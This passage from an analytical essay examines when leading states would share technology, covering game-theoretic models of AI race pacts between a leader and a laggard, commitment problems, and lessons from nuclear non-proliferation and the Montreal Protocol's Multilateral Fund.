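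Having a large number of states also helps less if everyone receives the benefit. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, reports that Snidal's conclusion fails for public goods (goods nobody can be excluded from) when many states care about both kinds of gain. The claim comes from a master's dissertation, so it deserves some caution, but the example above shows how it could be true. If all ten states gain 6, their average is also 6 and the giver's payoff returns to 4 − 6*r*. A giver worried about rank might therefore share a technology with one poor country but refuse to publish it for all.

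These formulas don't explain why a government should care about the gap at all. Robert Powell argued that a gap matters when a partner can turn its larger gain into military force and has some prospect of using that force to its advantage. By this reasoning, a leading state should worry little about a transfer that makes farms more productive and a great deal about one that improves missiles. Grieco found Powell's approach constructive but thought it ignored other important reasons for concern.

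### A promise the recipient cannot make

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments should usually be able to find a peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. In an influential 1995 article, James Fearon gave reasons why they might still fail. One is the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Transferring technology can create this problem even when nobody wants a war.

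Suppose two states divide a stake worth 100, and each would suffer losses worth 5 in a war over it. A transfer would raise the recipient's chance of winning such a war from 10 per cent to 30 per cent. The giver concedes only what the recipient could expect to get by fighting.

| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's chance of winning | 10% | 30% |
| Recipient's expected result from war | 10 − 5 = 5 | 30 − 5 = 25 |
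| Giver's expected result from war | 90 − 5 = 85 | 70 − 5 = 65 |
| Giver's share of a peaceful settlement | 95 | 75 |

Peace is possible in both columns, but the transfer leaves the giver with 20 less. The technology may also enlarge the stake by making both economies grow. If the stake becomes *S*, the recipient can demand 0.3*S* − 5, which leaves the giver 0.7*S* + 5. The giver recovers its original 95 only when *S* reaches about 129.

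Growth to 120 would therefore be too little, even though the two states' combined total would rise by 20. The giver would get 89 and the recipient 31. Both would prefer a deal that gave the giver 105 and the recipient 15 to no sharing at all. The recipient could sincerely promise to accept 15, but once it had the technology it could fight for 31, and no court could make it keep its word. The giver can foresee this, so it keeps the technology to itself and both states miss the gain.

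The example depends on the technology being useful in war. A vaccine would leave the recipient's chance of winning at 10 per cent, so the giver would gain from any growth in the stake. The transfer would also not improve the recipient's bargaining position if each side lost 50 by fighting, because the recipient would be worse off going to war with either a 10 or a 30 per cent chance of winning. Nuclear weapons may therefore make a leading state less afraid of sharing, unless it thinks the shared technology could defeat its deterrent.

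Power can also shift without any sharing. Suppose the weaker state will reach a 30 per cent chance of winning through its own efforts. The stronger state can expect 85 if it fights now and 75 if it waits and settles. With these figures, it would rather fight whenever the coming shift is above ten percentage points, because it would lose more from the shift than the 10 that war would waste. Powell later argued more generally that war becomes more likely when a shift in power is large and fast compared with the losses from fighting.

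Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider whether a government might attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. They see reasons to doubt it: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

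Analysts also disagree about how much such a lead would be worth. Rendall and colleagues cite some who fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, while Fearon argues that countermeasures could prevent this. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. A frightened government may act on the worst estimate, so a sharing agreement could reduce the danger by keeping the gap between two rivals steady.

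### A pact between a leader and a laggard

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain in which a lagging state stops pursuing one powerful technology and the leader gives it others. The name comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it for weapons.

Their model has two states, one of which starts with more knowledge of AI. Ordinary discoveries are useful in themselves, and one of them may eventually lead to *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that changes the strategic position of both states. Neither state knows how far away the breakthrough is. The game proceeds in rounds:

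1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, which harms both states.
3. If a state reaches transformative AI, the race ends. It receives a benefit in every later round, and the other state bears a cost in every later round.
4. Otherwise, the more advanced state chooses how much of its extra knowledge to share.

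The leader receives the whole benefit of knowledge that only it has, but once the laggard has it too, each receives half, so sharing is a sacrifice for the leader. The laggard gains more than its half because the leader has already tested the technology, and the laggard can use it without risking a new failure.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it keeps that discovery and gives the laggard one piece of older knowledge, so both advance and the gap stays the same. The leader does not share the final discovery that produces transformative AI. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share as agreed, the agreement ends and both behave from then on as they would have without it. Game theorists call this kind of permanent punishment a *grim trigger*.

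The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, but gives up its chance of winning. The leader secures the breakthrough for itself. Both face fewer accidents because only one is testing new systems. No outside authority is necessary, as long as each state would lose more from the race than it could gain by cheating.

Whether a leader and a laggard would both accept a pact in which the leader shares its discoveries and the laggard stops racing depends on the gap between them. If the laggard is close behind, it may prefer to try to overtake the leader. If it is far behind, the leader may see so little danger that it would rather keep its discoveries and let the laggard race. In between, there can be a range where the laggard's chance of winning is low enough for it to accept the pact but high enough for the leader to want one. Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks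 effect*.

In one of their worked cases, research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time, and each discovery has a one-in-ten chance of being the breakthrough. Every piece of knowledge is worth 0.9 a round. Failures from either state's research reduce each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 a round. After the race, the winner gains 1 a round and the loser loses 4. Both states would keep the pact only if the leader were two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one the laggard would break it, and at a gap of three or more the leader would. While the leader researches alone, the breakthrough has a 4 per cent chance of coming each round, so the pact would last 25 rounds on average.

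Lowering the stakes makes this pact impossible. If the loser loses 1 a round instead of 4, the laggard will accept the pact at any gap, since it has less to lose by letting the leader win. But the leader also has less to fear from a race, so it refuses at every gap. High stakes help here because they make the leader willing to give something up for safety from a rival.

The Goldilocks effect appears only under some conditions. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept a pact or drop out, in which case the leader shares nothing. A leader that suffers badly from the laggard's accidents may be willing to share even when the gap is very large. If ordinary discoveries are so valuable that neither state will hold back, a pact is impossible whatever the size of the gap.

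The leader might instead try to pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But the gap then widens with every discovery, which gives the leader less and less reason to keep paying. Once the laggard is too far behind to race, the leader can stop paying. A laggard that expects this will resume racing just before that point, so the leader will stop paying a little earlier, and the agreement can unravel back to the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough that its threat to race is believable. Cash does work for some parameter values in the model, including some for which sharing knowledge does not.

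Remote access to an AI system is probably more like cash than knowledge in this respect. A government may earn a lot by using a foreign system but learn little about how to build one, so it becomes less able to return to the race. The chip factories, trained engineers and technical designs that worry security officials would also preserve a lagging state's threat to return.

### How far can the model be trusted?

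Because real states keep secrets, Stafford and Trager also tested versions of the pact in which one side could cheat undetected. A laggard that can do secret research may still honor the pact if the breakthrough is likely to take a long time, or if accidents are frequent or harmful enough. When the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share something at fixed intervals. But if the leader has nothing new to share, the laggard cannot tell whether it is cheating, so even an honest leader may end up in a race.

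Verification would also be difficult, because research knowledge does not come in units. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over everything it had learned up to a certain date, or release particular achievements on a schedule. Both sides would still have to agree on what counted as old knowledge and what counted as forbidden research, which might take years. Those terms matter more in a long-lasting agreement, so each side has a reason to hold out for better ones.

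The model also assumes that the laggard can stop research for many rounds and then restart with the same chance of success. A real laboratory would lose people, equipment and working habits, so the laggard's threat to restart, which supports the pact, could weaken over time even if the leader shared honestly. An agreement might have to let the laggard keep a research base, which would reassure the laggard but make it harder for the leader to tell permitted work from preparation for a race.

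The model has only two states, and neither can attack or sabotage the other. Stafford and Trager acknowledge both limits and note that an agreement that suits the participants may be bad for everyone else. They cite the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a historical example of a similar bargain, although it involved many states and a weapon that already existed.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that rivals may hold back without any technology transfer. In their model, two firms' capabilities can advance faster than safety does. Once the leading firm passes the safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low and the firms do not value the future too highly, both race for ever. When the risk is high, perpetual racing cannot be an equilibrium, because at least one firm would want to change its plan alone. At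 intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are possible, so expectations can decide the result.

Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a transfer would add little when both governments already fear the same disaster. It might matter most at the intermediate level, where it could help them settle on restraint. Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model too, because a firm that can build new capabilities long before its rival sees them can gain a larger lead by abandoning restraint. Faster progress in safety favours restraint, although in practice safer systems might encourage people to take more risks.

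### Who has anything to bargain with?

Very few poor states could enter a race to transformative AI, so a leader that fears only competition has no reason to pay Malawi or Bolivia to stay out. The case for sharing with such countries has to be based on something other than rivalry.

India and Brazil are different because they have large economies and scientific communities. They may be unable to match the United States or China, but they could host data centres, develop systems one step behind the leaders, or join one side's group against the other. Stafford and Trager do not model a middle power choosing between two leaders. Such a state could use an offer from one as leverage with the other, and each leader might share more than it would if it were the only one. That could benefit the recipient but do little for international order, especially if the two leaders ask for incompatible promises.

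A country can also have bargaining power because others depend on what it makes. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is poor, but Malaysia, which tests and packages a substantial share of the world's chips, was still below the World Bank's high-income line in 2023. A leader may share with such places because it needs them, even though they are not trying to build the most powerful systems.

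These states can do damage by withholding supplies or by selling to a rival. Offering them protection or access to advanced AI may secure their cooperation, but it may also make the rival feel surrounded. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A transfer that strengthened a leading state's control over Taiwan's chips could therefore intensify the rivalry that other forms of sharing might ease.

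Making offers only to states that lag behind but could still threaten the leader also creates a bad incentive. A state too far behind to be a threat receives nothing, so it may start or expand a programme to qualify. States that stayed out of the race might reasonably resent others profiting from joining it. An offer open to every state that accepted the same rules would reduce this problem, though it would cost more and be harder to adjust to each state's position.

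Allies may accept weaker guarantees than rivals would. As Stafford and Trager point out, minor powers protected by another country's nuclear weapons will take risks that a major power would refuse when giving up a technology. Japan might therefore accept an American promise of access that China would consider worthless. Such promises would then be easiest to make to the leader's existing allies, while rivals would be the least likely to believe them, even though convincing rivals would do the most to prevent a race.

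### Promises from a state too strong to punish

Stafford and Trager's game effectively stops when the leader reaches transformative AI, and under their pact the laggard suffers the harm of losing from then on. A government that gave up its own programme would probably want a share of the gains after the breakthrough as well. But by then the leader might be too powerful for anyone to force it to share them.

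Suppose the leader has promised the laggard 10 a year. Before the breakthrough, the laggard could do the leader 30 a year in damage by resuming research, withholding supplies or joining a rival, so keeping the promise makes sense. If the breakthrough reduces that potential damage to 2, the leader saves 8 a year by breaking the promise. A laggard that expects this may refuse the agreement at the start, even if both would have been better off with it.

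The size of the gains has the opposite effect. If transformative AI made the leader many times richer, saving 10 a year might not be worth the damage to its reputation or the dispute at home that would follow a breach. A promise of money could then survive because it was cheap to keep. A promise to give others a veto over how the leader used its most powerful systems is more likely to fail, because it would remain a sacrifice however rich the leader became.

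Proposals for making such agreements believable often begin with *phasing*, in which each side takes a small step, checks that the other has done the same, and then takes the next. A laggard might pause its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the leader stopped sharing. If the leader owed 100 in ten equal parts and broke the agreement early on, the laggard would lose only the next 10 before it could respond. But if the leader became too strong to punish after the sixth part, the laggard could lose all of the remaining 40. Phasing therefore works best if the leader delivers most of what it owes before the breakthrough, but neither side knows when that will be.

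Another proposal is *escrow*, in which both governments deposit money or other resources with a neutral party. A government that breaks the agreement loses its deposit, perhaps to the other side. For this to work, the stronger state must be unable to seize the deposits, and its own must be valuable enough that losing it would still matter even if very fast growth made that state much richer.

Outside verification deals with secrecy. Inspectors could visit data centres, as the IAEA visits nuclear sites, and future chips might be able to report or limit large training runs. These checks could assure the leader that the laggard had stopped, and assure the laggard that the leader was sharing what it owed. They would also give other states time to react to a breach. But once the leader could ignore that reaction, even good inspections would only alert other states to the breach, not help them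 stop it.

Governments can also put an agreement into a ratified treaty, specify penalties in advance, and build a record of keeping smaller promises. These steps make a breach more embarrassing and help officials at home who want to honour the agreement. They are useful while the leader still needs other states' cooperation. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could also help countries make binding commitments. The laggard would then have to trust the AI that enforced the agreement, which the leader may well have built.

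A recipient gets more protection from things the giver cannot take back, such as trained engineers, a working factory or its own copy of an AI system. But the recipient's government may keep the benefit and return to the race, and these things can raise its military power, which is how the giver lost 20 in the earlier example. Remote access is safer for the giver but leaves the recipient without that protection.

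## Did sharing civilian nuclear technology hold the non-proliferation order together?

Since the 1950s, governments have offered other states reactors, fuel and training in exchange for promises not to build nuclear weapons. These deals provide a long record of the kind of bargain that Stafford and Trager describe. The first American plan for controlling atomic energy was more ambitious, and it failed.

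### From monopoly to bargain

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, proposed that an international body take over every dangerous stage of nuclear work, beginning with the uranium mines. Governments would keep the safer activities, such as research with small reactors. In June Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a modified plan that added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. He said the United States would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working.

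The Soviet Union responded within days with a plan that reversed the order, so that states would ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up controls. Each government was asking the other to trust a promise it could later break. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have let in inspectors and stopped its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and could change its mind. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. The talks had failed by the end of the year. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) think there were more than enough reasons for them to fail, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world.

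Congress had meanwhile barred officials from sharing nuclear know-how, even with Britain, which had worked on the wartime bomb project. Secrecy did little to delay other countries' bombs. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952. President Dwight Eisenhower decided to trade away some of the American lead while it lasted, as Gilpin's theory would suggest. In December 1953 he proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and electricity. The programme became known as Atoms for Peace.

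The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and inspect its use. The shared pool of uranium stayed small, and most technology moved through bilateral agreements. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, counts more than 2,000 of these between 1950 and 2000. American officials expected to gain influence from them. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, quotes a 1957 National Security Council report that predicted American leadership in civilian technology would make other states more willing to accept checks against military use.

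The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned this practice into a general bargain. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

| Article | What the parties agreed | How firm the duty is |
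|---|---|---|
| II | Non-nuclear states will not make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them | Applies in full from the day a state joins |
| III | Non-nuclear states will accept IAEA checks, called *safeguards*, on all their peaceful nuclear material | Inspectors visit and report |
| IV | All parties have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to help others will do so, with regard for the needs of developing countries | No amount, deadline or fund |
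| VI | All parties will negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | No timetable and no inspectors |

A country like Malawi gave up almost nothing by renouncing the bomb, while Sweden and Switzerland, which had both seriously considered building one, gave up a real option. All the non-nuclear states accepted a legal inequality that might last indefinitely, and the promises they received were much vaguer than the ones they made. The IAEA's funding is also uneven, since members must help pay for inspections, while the agency's technical help to poorer countries depends mostly on voluntary contributions.

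Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised non-nuclear states low-cost access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which American and Soviet engineers hoped to use to dig canals and reach natural gas. The technique never became practical, so those states received no benefits under the article.

Non-nuclear states also gained security from the treaty, because their neighbours gave up the bomb too. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* describes the treaty as resting partly on this collective security among non-nuclear states. A government might therefore find membership worthwhile even if it never received a reactor.

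### India's reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to help India build a research reactor near Bombay, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. Indian engineers then built a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from this reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

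India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it broke no treaty obligation. It also denied breaking its promise to Canada, saying the explosion was peaceful. Canada disagreed and ended nuclear cooperation with India.

The reactor probably brought the test forward rather than making it possible. India had its own able physicists and a strong motive after losing a border war to China in 1962 and watching China test a bomb two years later. Shared technology had also helped China build its bomb. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that the Soviet Union supplied parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants and trained Chinese technicians between 1958 and 1960. China later helped Pakistan, which sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

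After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree common rules for selling it. From 1978 the United States would export only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992. Washington has since asked some buyers for more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes agreements in which the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan gave up making nuclear fuel. Governments that had joined the treaty and kept its rules could fairly object that such conditions limited their right to peaceful technology.

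### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

India is a single case, but several researchers have looked for a general pattern. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used his data on cooperation agreements and found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to finish them, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying an ordinary reactor raised the risk, and he concluded that no form of nuclear help was proliferation-proof.

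Kroenig looked only at *sensitive* assistance, which he defined as helping a state design or build weapons, supplying it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it build plants that could produce such material. This definition excluded reactors. He found 12 recipients between 1945 and 2000 and used a hazard model, which estimates how much a factor changes the chance that a state without the bomb acquires it in any given year. With wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors held constant, sensitive assistance raised that chance by 711 per cent, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among the 18 states with weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent. When Kroenig matched recipients with similar states that had received no such assistance, the increase was more than 1,200 per cent.

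Only nine states acquired the bomb in those years, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. With so few cases, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The standard error on the 711 per cent figure implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about twice the normal risk to about 28 times. Kroenig's result held when he dropped China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time.

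Kroenig also measures help only as yes or no, so very different amounts count the same. Israel received a large reactor, a reprocessing plant and a weapon design from France, and went from a small research programme to its first bomb in less than a decade. Egypt counts as a recipient too, because of French help with reprocessing in 1980, but Kroenig also uses it as an example of a country that made no progress because it lacked a willing supplier.

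In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation. Miller reports that they found a higher risk of proliferation among states that received the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. Much of the agency's other work, such as cancer treatment and crop research, has little to do with making weapons.

Miller asked whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek the bomb. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a power reactor in operation or under construction and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 that did pursue them after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity, only five had started an energy programme first. Of those five, only Argentina had a working power reactor when it began its pursuit, and scholars disagree about whether it ever meant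 to build a bomb. Miller also compared countries year by year and found that those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to start seeking weapons, and that their weapons programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counts, so the same country can support or weaken the case against sharing. Fuhrmann considers help of the kind India received, a research reactor, dangerous. Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance excludes that reactor, so India is not on his list of recipients. Miller includes India among the five countries that began an energy programme before seeking weapons, although the plutonium for its 1974 test came from the research reactor, not a power station.

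Selection is a deeper problem, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for nuclear technology. The wish for weapons may therefore cause the transfer, rather than result from it. Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann's article on why states give civilian nuclear help finds that they use it to strengthen allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country with a dangerous enemy is also more likely to want a bomb. Matching similar countries reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because researchers cannot match governments on intentions they keep secret. Kroenig's comparison among states that already had weapons programmes deals with the problem better, and it gives the smaller figure of 338 per cent.

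The pressures on a recipient also depend on which technology it gets. Miller argues that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder. The programme gives foreign companies, inspectors and intelligence agencies a view of what the country is doing, and it gives the country more to lose from sanctions, since most power reactors run on fuel that few countries make. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programmes and only 12 produced fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. An enrichment plant, by contrast, makes its owner less dependent on foreign fuel and can produce material for a bomb.

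Kroenig and Miller can therefore both be right. Help with enrichment or reprocessing appears to be dangerous, while power stations that need imported fuel appear to be fairly safe as long as suppliers are willing to cut off the fuel. Fuhrmann's broader warning is harder to reconcile with Miller's results, perhaps partly because the agreements he studies include training and research reactors, while Miller looks only at power stations. Miller's result is also weaker than it may sound, because with only 17 countries seeking weapons, a moderate increase in risk could easily not be statistically significant.

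### What kept the treaty together?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the wider system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. This may be true, but it leaves open which part of the system was responsible.

Sharing civilian technology can explain only part of why the order held. When Miller counted, at least 160 of the treaty's 191 parties had no working nuclear power station. Many received smaller benefits, such as radiotherapy equipment, but these alone are unlikely to have kept them from building weapons, which most could not have built anyway. Industrial states like West Germany, Japan and South Korea made the decisions that mattered most, and they had other reasons for restraint.

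Alliances also appear to have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In Kroenig's main model, a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state was associated with a more than 80 per cent lower risk of acquiring the bomb. This result is only weakly significant, and the effect fades among states that already had weapons programmes. It does, however, fit the cases of Japan and West Germany, which faced nuclear-armed rivals and had the industry to build weapons but relied on American protection.

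The United States also put pressure on allies. In the 1970s, companies and governments planned to sell reprocessing or enrichment technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, always for the stated purpose of generating electricity. Miller reports that the United States wholly or partly succeeded in stopping the exports or tightening the safeguards in all five cases. South Korea and Taiwan also depended on the United States for their defence, so it could threaten them with much more than the loss of a reactor. Pakistan, which had other suppliers and a nuclear rival next door, eventually built nuclear weapons.

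Inspection had a mixed record. Iraq joined the treaty and accepted inspectors, but it secretly acquired enrichment technology during the 1980s and was probably only a few years from a crude bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. In 1983 the CIA reported that it had found no weapons programme, and it wrongly expected Iraq to need a foreign reactor first. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but only in states that agree to them.

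The superpowers' own interests came first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a study in which Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other. By then, both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union controlled its allies' nuclear programmes through fuel supplies, much as the United States did through exports and alliances.

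Sharing and pressure worked together, because a supplier can threaten to cut off only what it has been supplying. Civilian technology gave the leading states a way to punish a recipient and a reason to keep watching it. On this evidence, I think sharing played a supporting role, mainly as a source of leverage. I see little sign that it worked through gratitude or a sense of fairness. Recipients' dependence on their suppliers also made them resent the terms, as Krasner's argument about vulnerable states would predict.

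In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for fuel for its civilian reactors, money, and assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. The fuel arrived, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Other governments wondering whether to give up a weapon will have noticed that the assurances did not protect Ukraine.

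### Unequal obligations

Staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty has not always cut a state off from civilian nuclear technology. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed its members to sell such technology to India, which kept its weapons and still refused to sign. The group made this exception for strategic and commercial reasons, but the exception gave India much of what Article IV was supposed to reserve for states that had renounced nuclear weapons.

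Disarmament has caused more anger. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, a figure that Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) takes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But most of the cuts came from deals between Washington and Moscow, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. In 1995 the non-nuclear states had agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, giving up their best chance to threaten to let it lapse.

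In 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, and more than 70 states have joined, none of which has nuclear weapons. Its supporters have not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the ban repeats their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They are protesting within the non-proliferation order more than defecting from it. Their protest is mainly about the inequality between states with and without nuclear weapons, which sharing more civilian nuclear technology would not have resolved.

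The parties review the Non-Proliferation Treaty about every five years. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed document, the third review in a row to fail. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this had never happened before. The main obstacle, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

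Both sides in the dispute over Iran could appeal to the treaty's bargain. Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade, and AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had refused inspectors access to the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. Iran claimed a right to civilian technology and said that two nuclear-armed states had attacked facilities under international safeguards. The treaty does not specify how close to a bomb a peaceful programme may come, so the dispute is partly about what Article IV allows.

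The five recognised nuclear powers agreed on very little else, but they worked together to weaken the text on disarmament. The draft lost its references to a successor to New START, to promises not to use nuclear weapons first and to the expansion of arsenals, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that Russia, China and Iran blocked even a procedural decision on improving future reviews, and suggests that something else might have made the conference fail if Iran had not. The treaty's legal obligations remain in force despite the failure.

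### How much carries over to AI?

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful, partly because it shows what will not work, though many critics dismiss it because the technologies are so different. The Baruch Plan is an example of what did not work. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals to reject AI proposals that would do the same for today's leader.

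Nuclear fuel gave suppliers leverage because a power station needs fresh fuel every year or two. In AI, a supplier's leverage depends on what it shares. Remote access to an AI system gives the supplier even more control than fuel does, but a chip can work for years after delivery, and a recipient with a copy of a trained model can make more copies. Hatz notes that releasing trained models has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. This matters for plans that treat advanced chips like uranium, such as "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes as explicitly modelled on Eisenhower's programme.

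Inspectors of AI would also lack a clear line to enforce. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, and weapons generally use about 90 per cent, so a laboratory can measure how close a country's uranium is to weapons grade. A general AI system that can find faults in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's power grid. Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. States also disagree about how dangerous AI is.

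Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear technology and AI that affects whether a leading state would share. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, more weapons add little to its security. They see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop being useful. The nuclear powers could sell reactors without weakening their own deterrent. A leading AI state would be sharing a technology that supports both its economy and its armed forces, so it may have more reason to worry about relative gains than the reactor sellers did.

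## What happened when treaties promised poorer states ozone, seabed and vaccine technology?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty created a duty to share civilian technology but set no amount or deadline and provided no fund. Governments have made more specific promises about technologies with little military use, where fear of strengthening the recipient should be less of an obstacle. Poorer states received most of what the ozone treaty offered them. They received none of the seabed mining technology promised in the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, and Covid-19 vaccines reached them late.

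The broadest promise never became a treaty. The states behind the 1974 declaration had asked for a code of conduct on technology transfer, and in 1976 the UN's trade and development conference began preparing one. Poorer states wanted binding rules against restrictive licences, such as those that bar buyers from exporting goods made with the technology. Rich states, where most of the licensing companies were based, would accept only voluntary guidelines. The two sides also disagreed about whose law should settle disputes, and the talks ended in 1985 without a code. The code would have covered every industry at a cost nobody could estimate, and it would not have solved any particular problem that rich governments themselves faced.

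### The ozone bargain

In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to cut their use of CFCs. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recounts that developing countries got a grace period, during which they could use more of the chemicals before their own limits began. For most of them, the grace period was ten years.

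China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They used few CFCs per person but expected many households to buy refrigerators, and they objected to paying for substitutes to repair damage that rich countries had done. At a meeting in London in 1990, the protocol's members set up the Multilateral Fund, which uses rich countries' contributions to cover developing countries' *incremental costs*, meaning the extra expense of complying with the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

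The fund buys technology from its owners rather than forcing them to hand it over. Its current work includes cutting the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier ozone-damaging chemicals but warm the climate. According to a report by the Multilateral Fund (2025), it will pay for the patents, designs and royalties needed to cut HFCs. It will also pay to train technicians and customs officers, and compensate factory owners for lost profits and workers for lost jobs.

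Most payments have a ceiling, and donors know roughly what cuts they are funding and how much they will pay. A factory making household refrigerators can receive up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs it stops using, so one that used 100 tonnes a year could get about $1.4 million. A small country that needs less than 15 tonnes a year to service its equipment gets $135,000 for making the first 10 per cent cut.

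Poorer states have rarely had as much control over other countries' money as they have in this fund. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from rich ones. In 2025 the first group included Togo, Lesotho and China, and the second included Japan and the United States. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can spend the money alone.

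The sums have been modest. *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), reports that the fund started with $240 million for 1991–93. By the end of 2025 it had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and 87 per cent of the projects were complete. The approvals average about $125 million a year, less than a hundredth of the extra aid the Brandt Commission had asked for.

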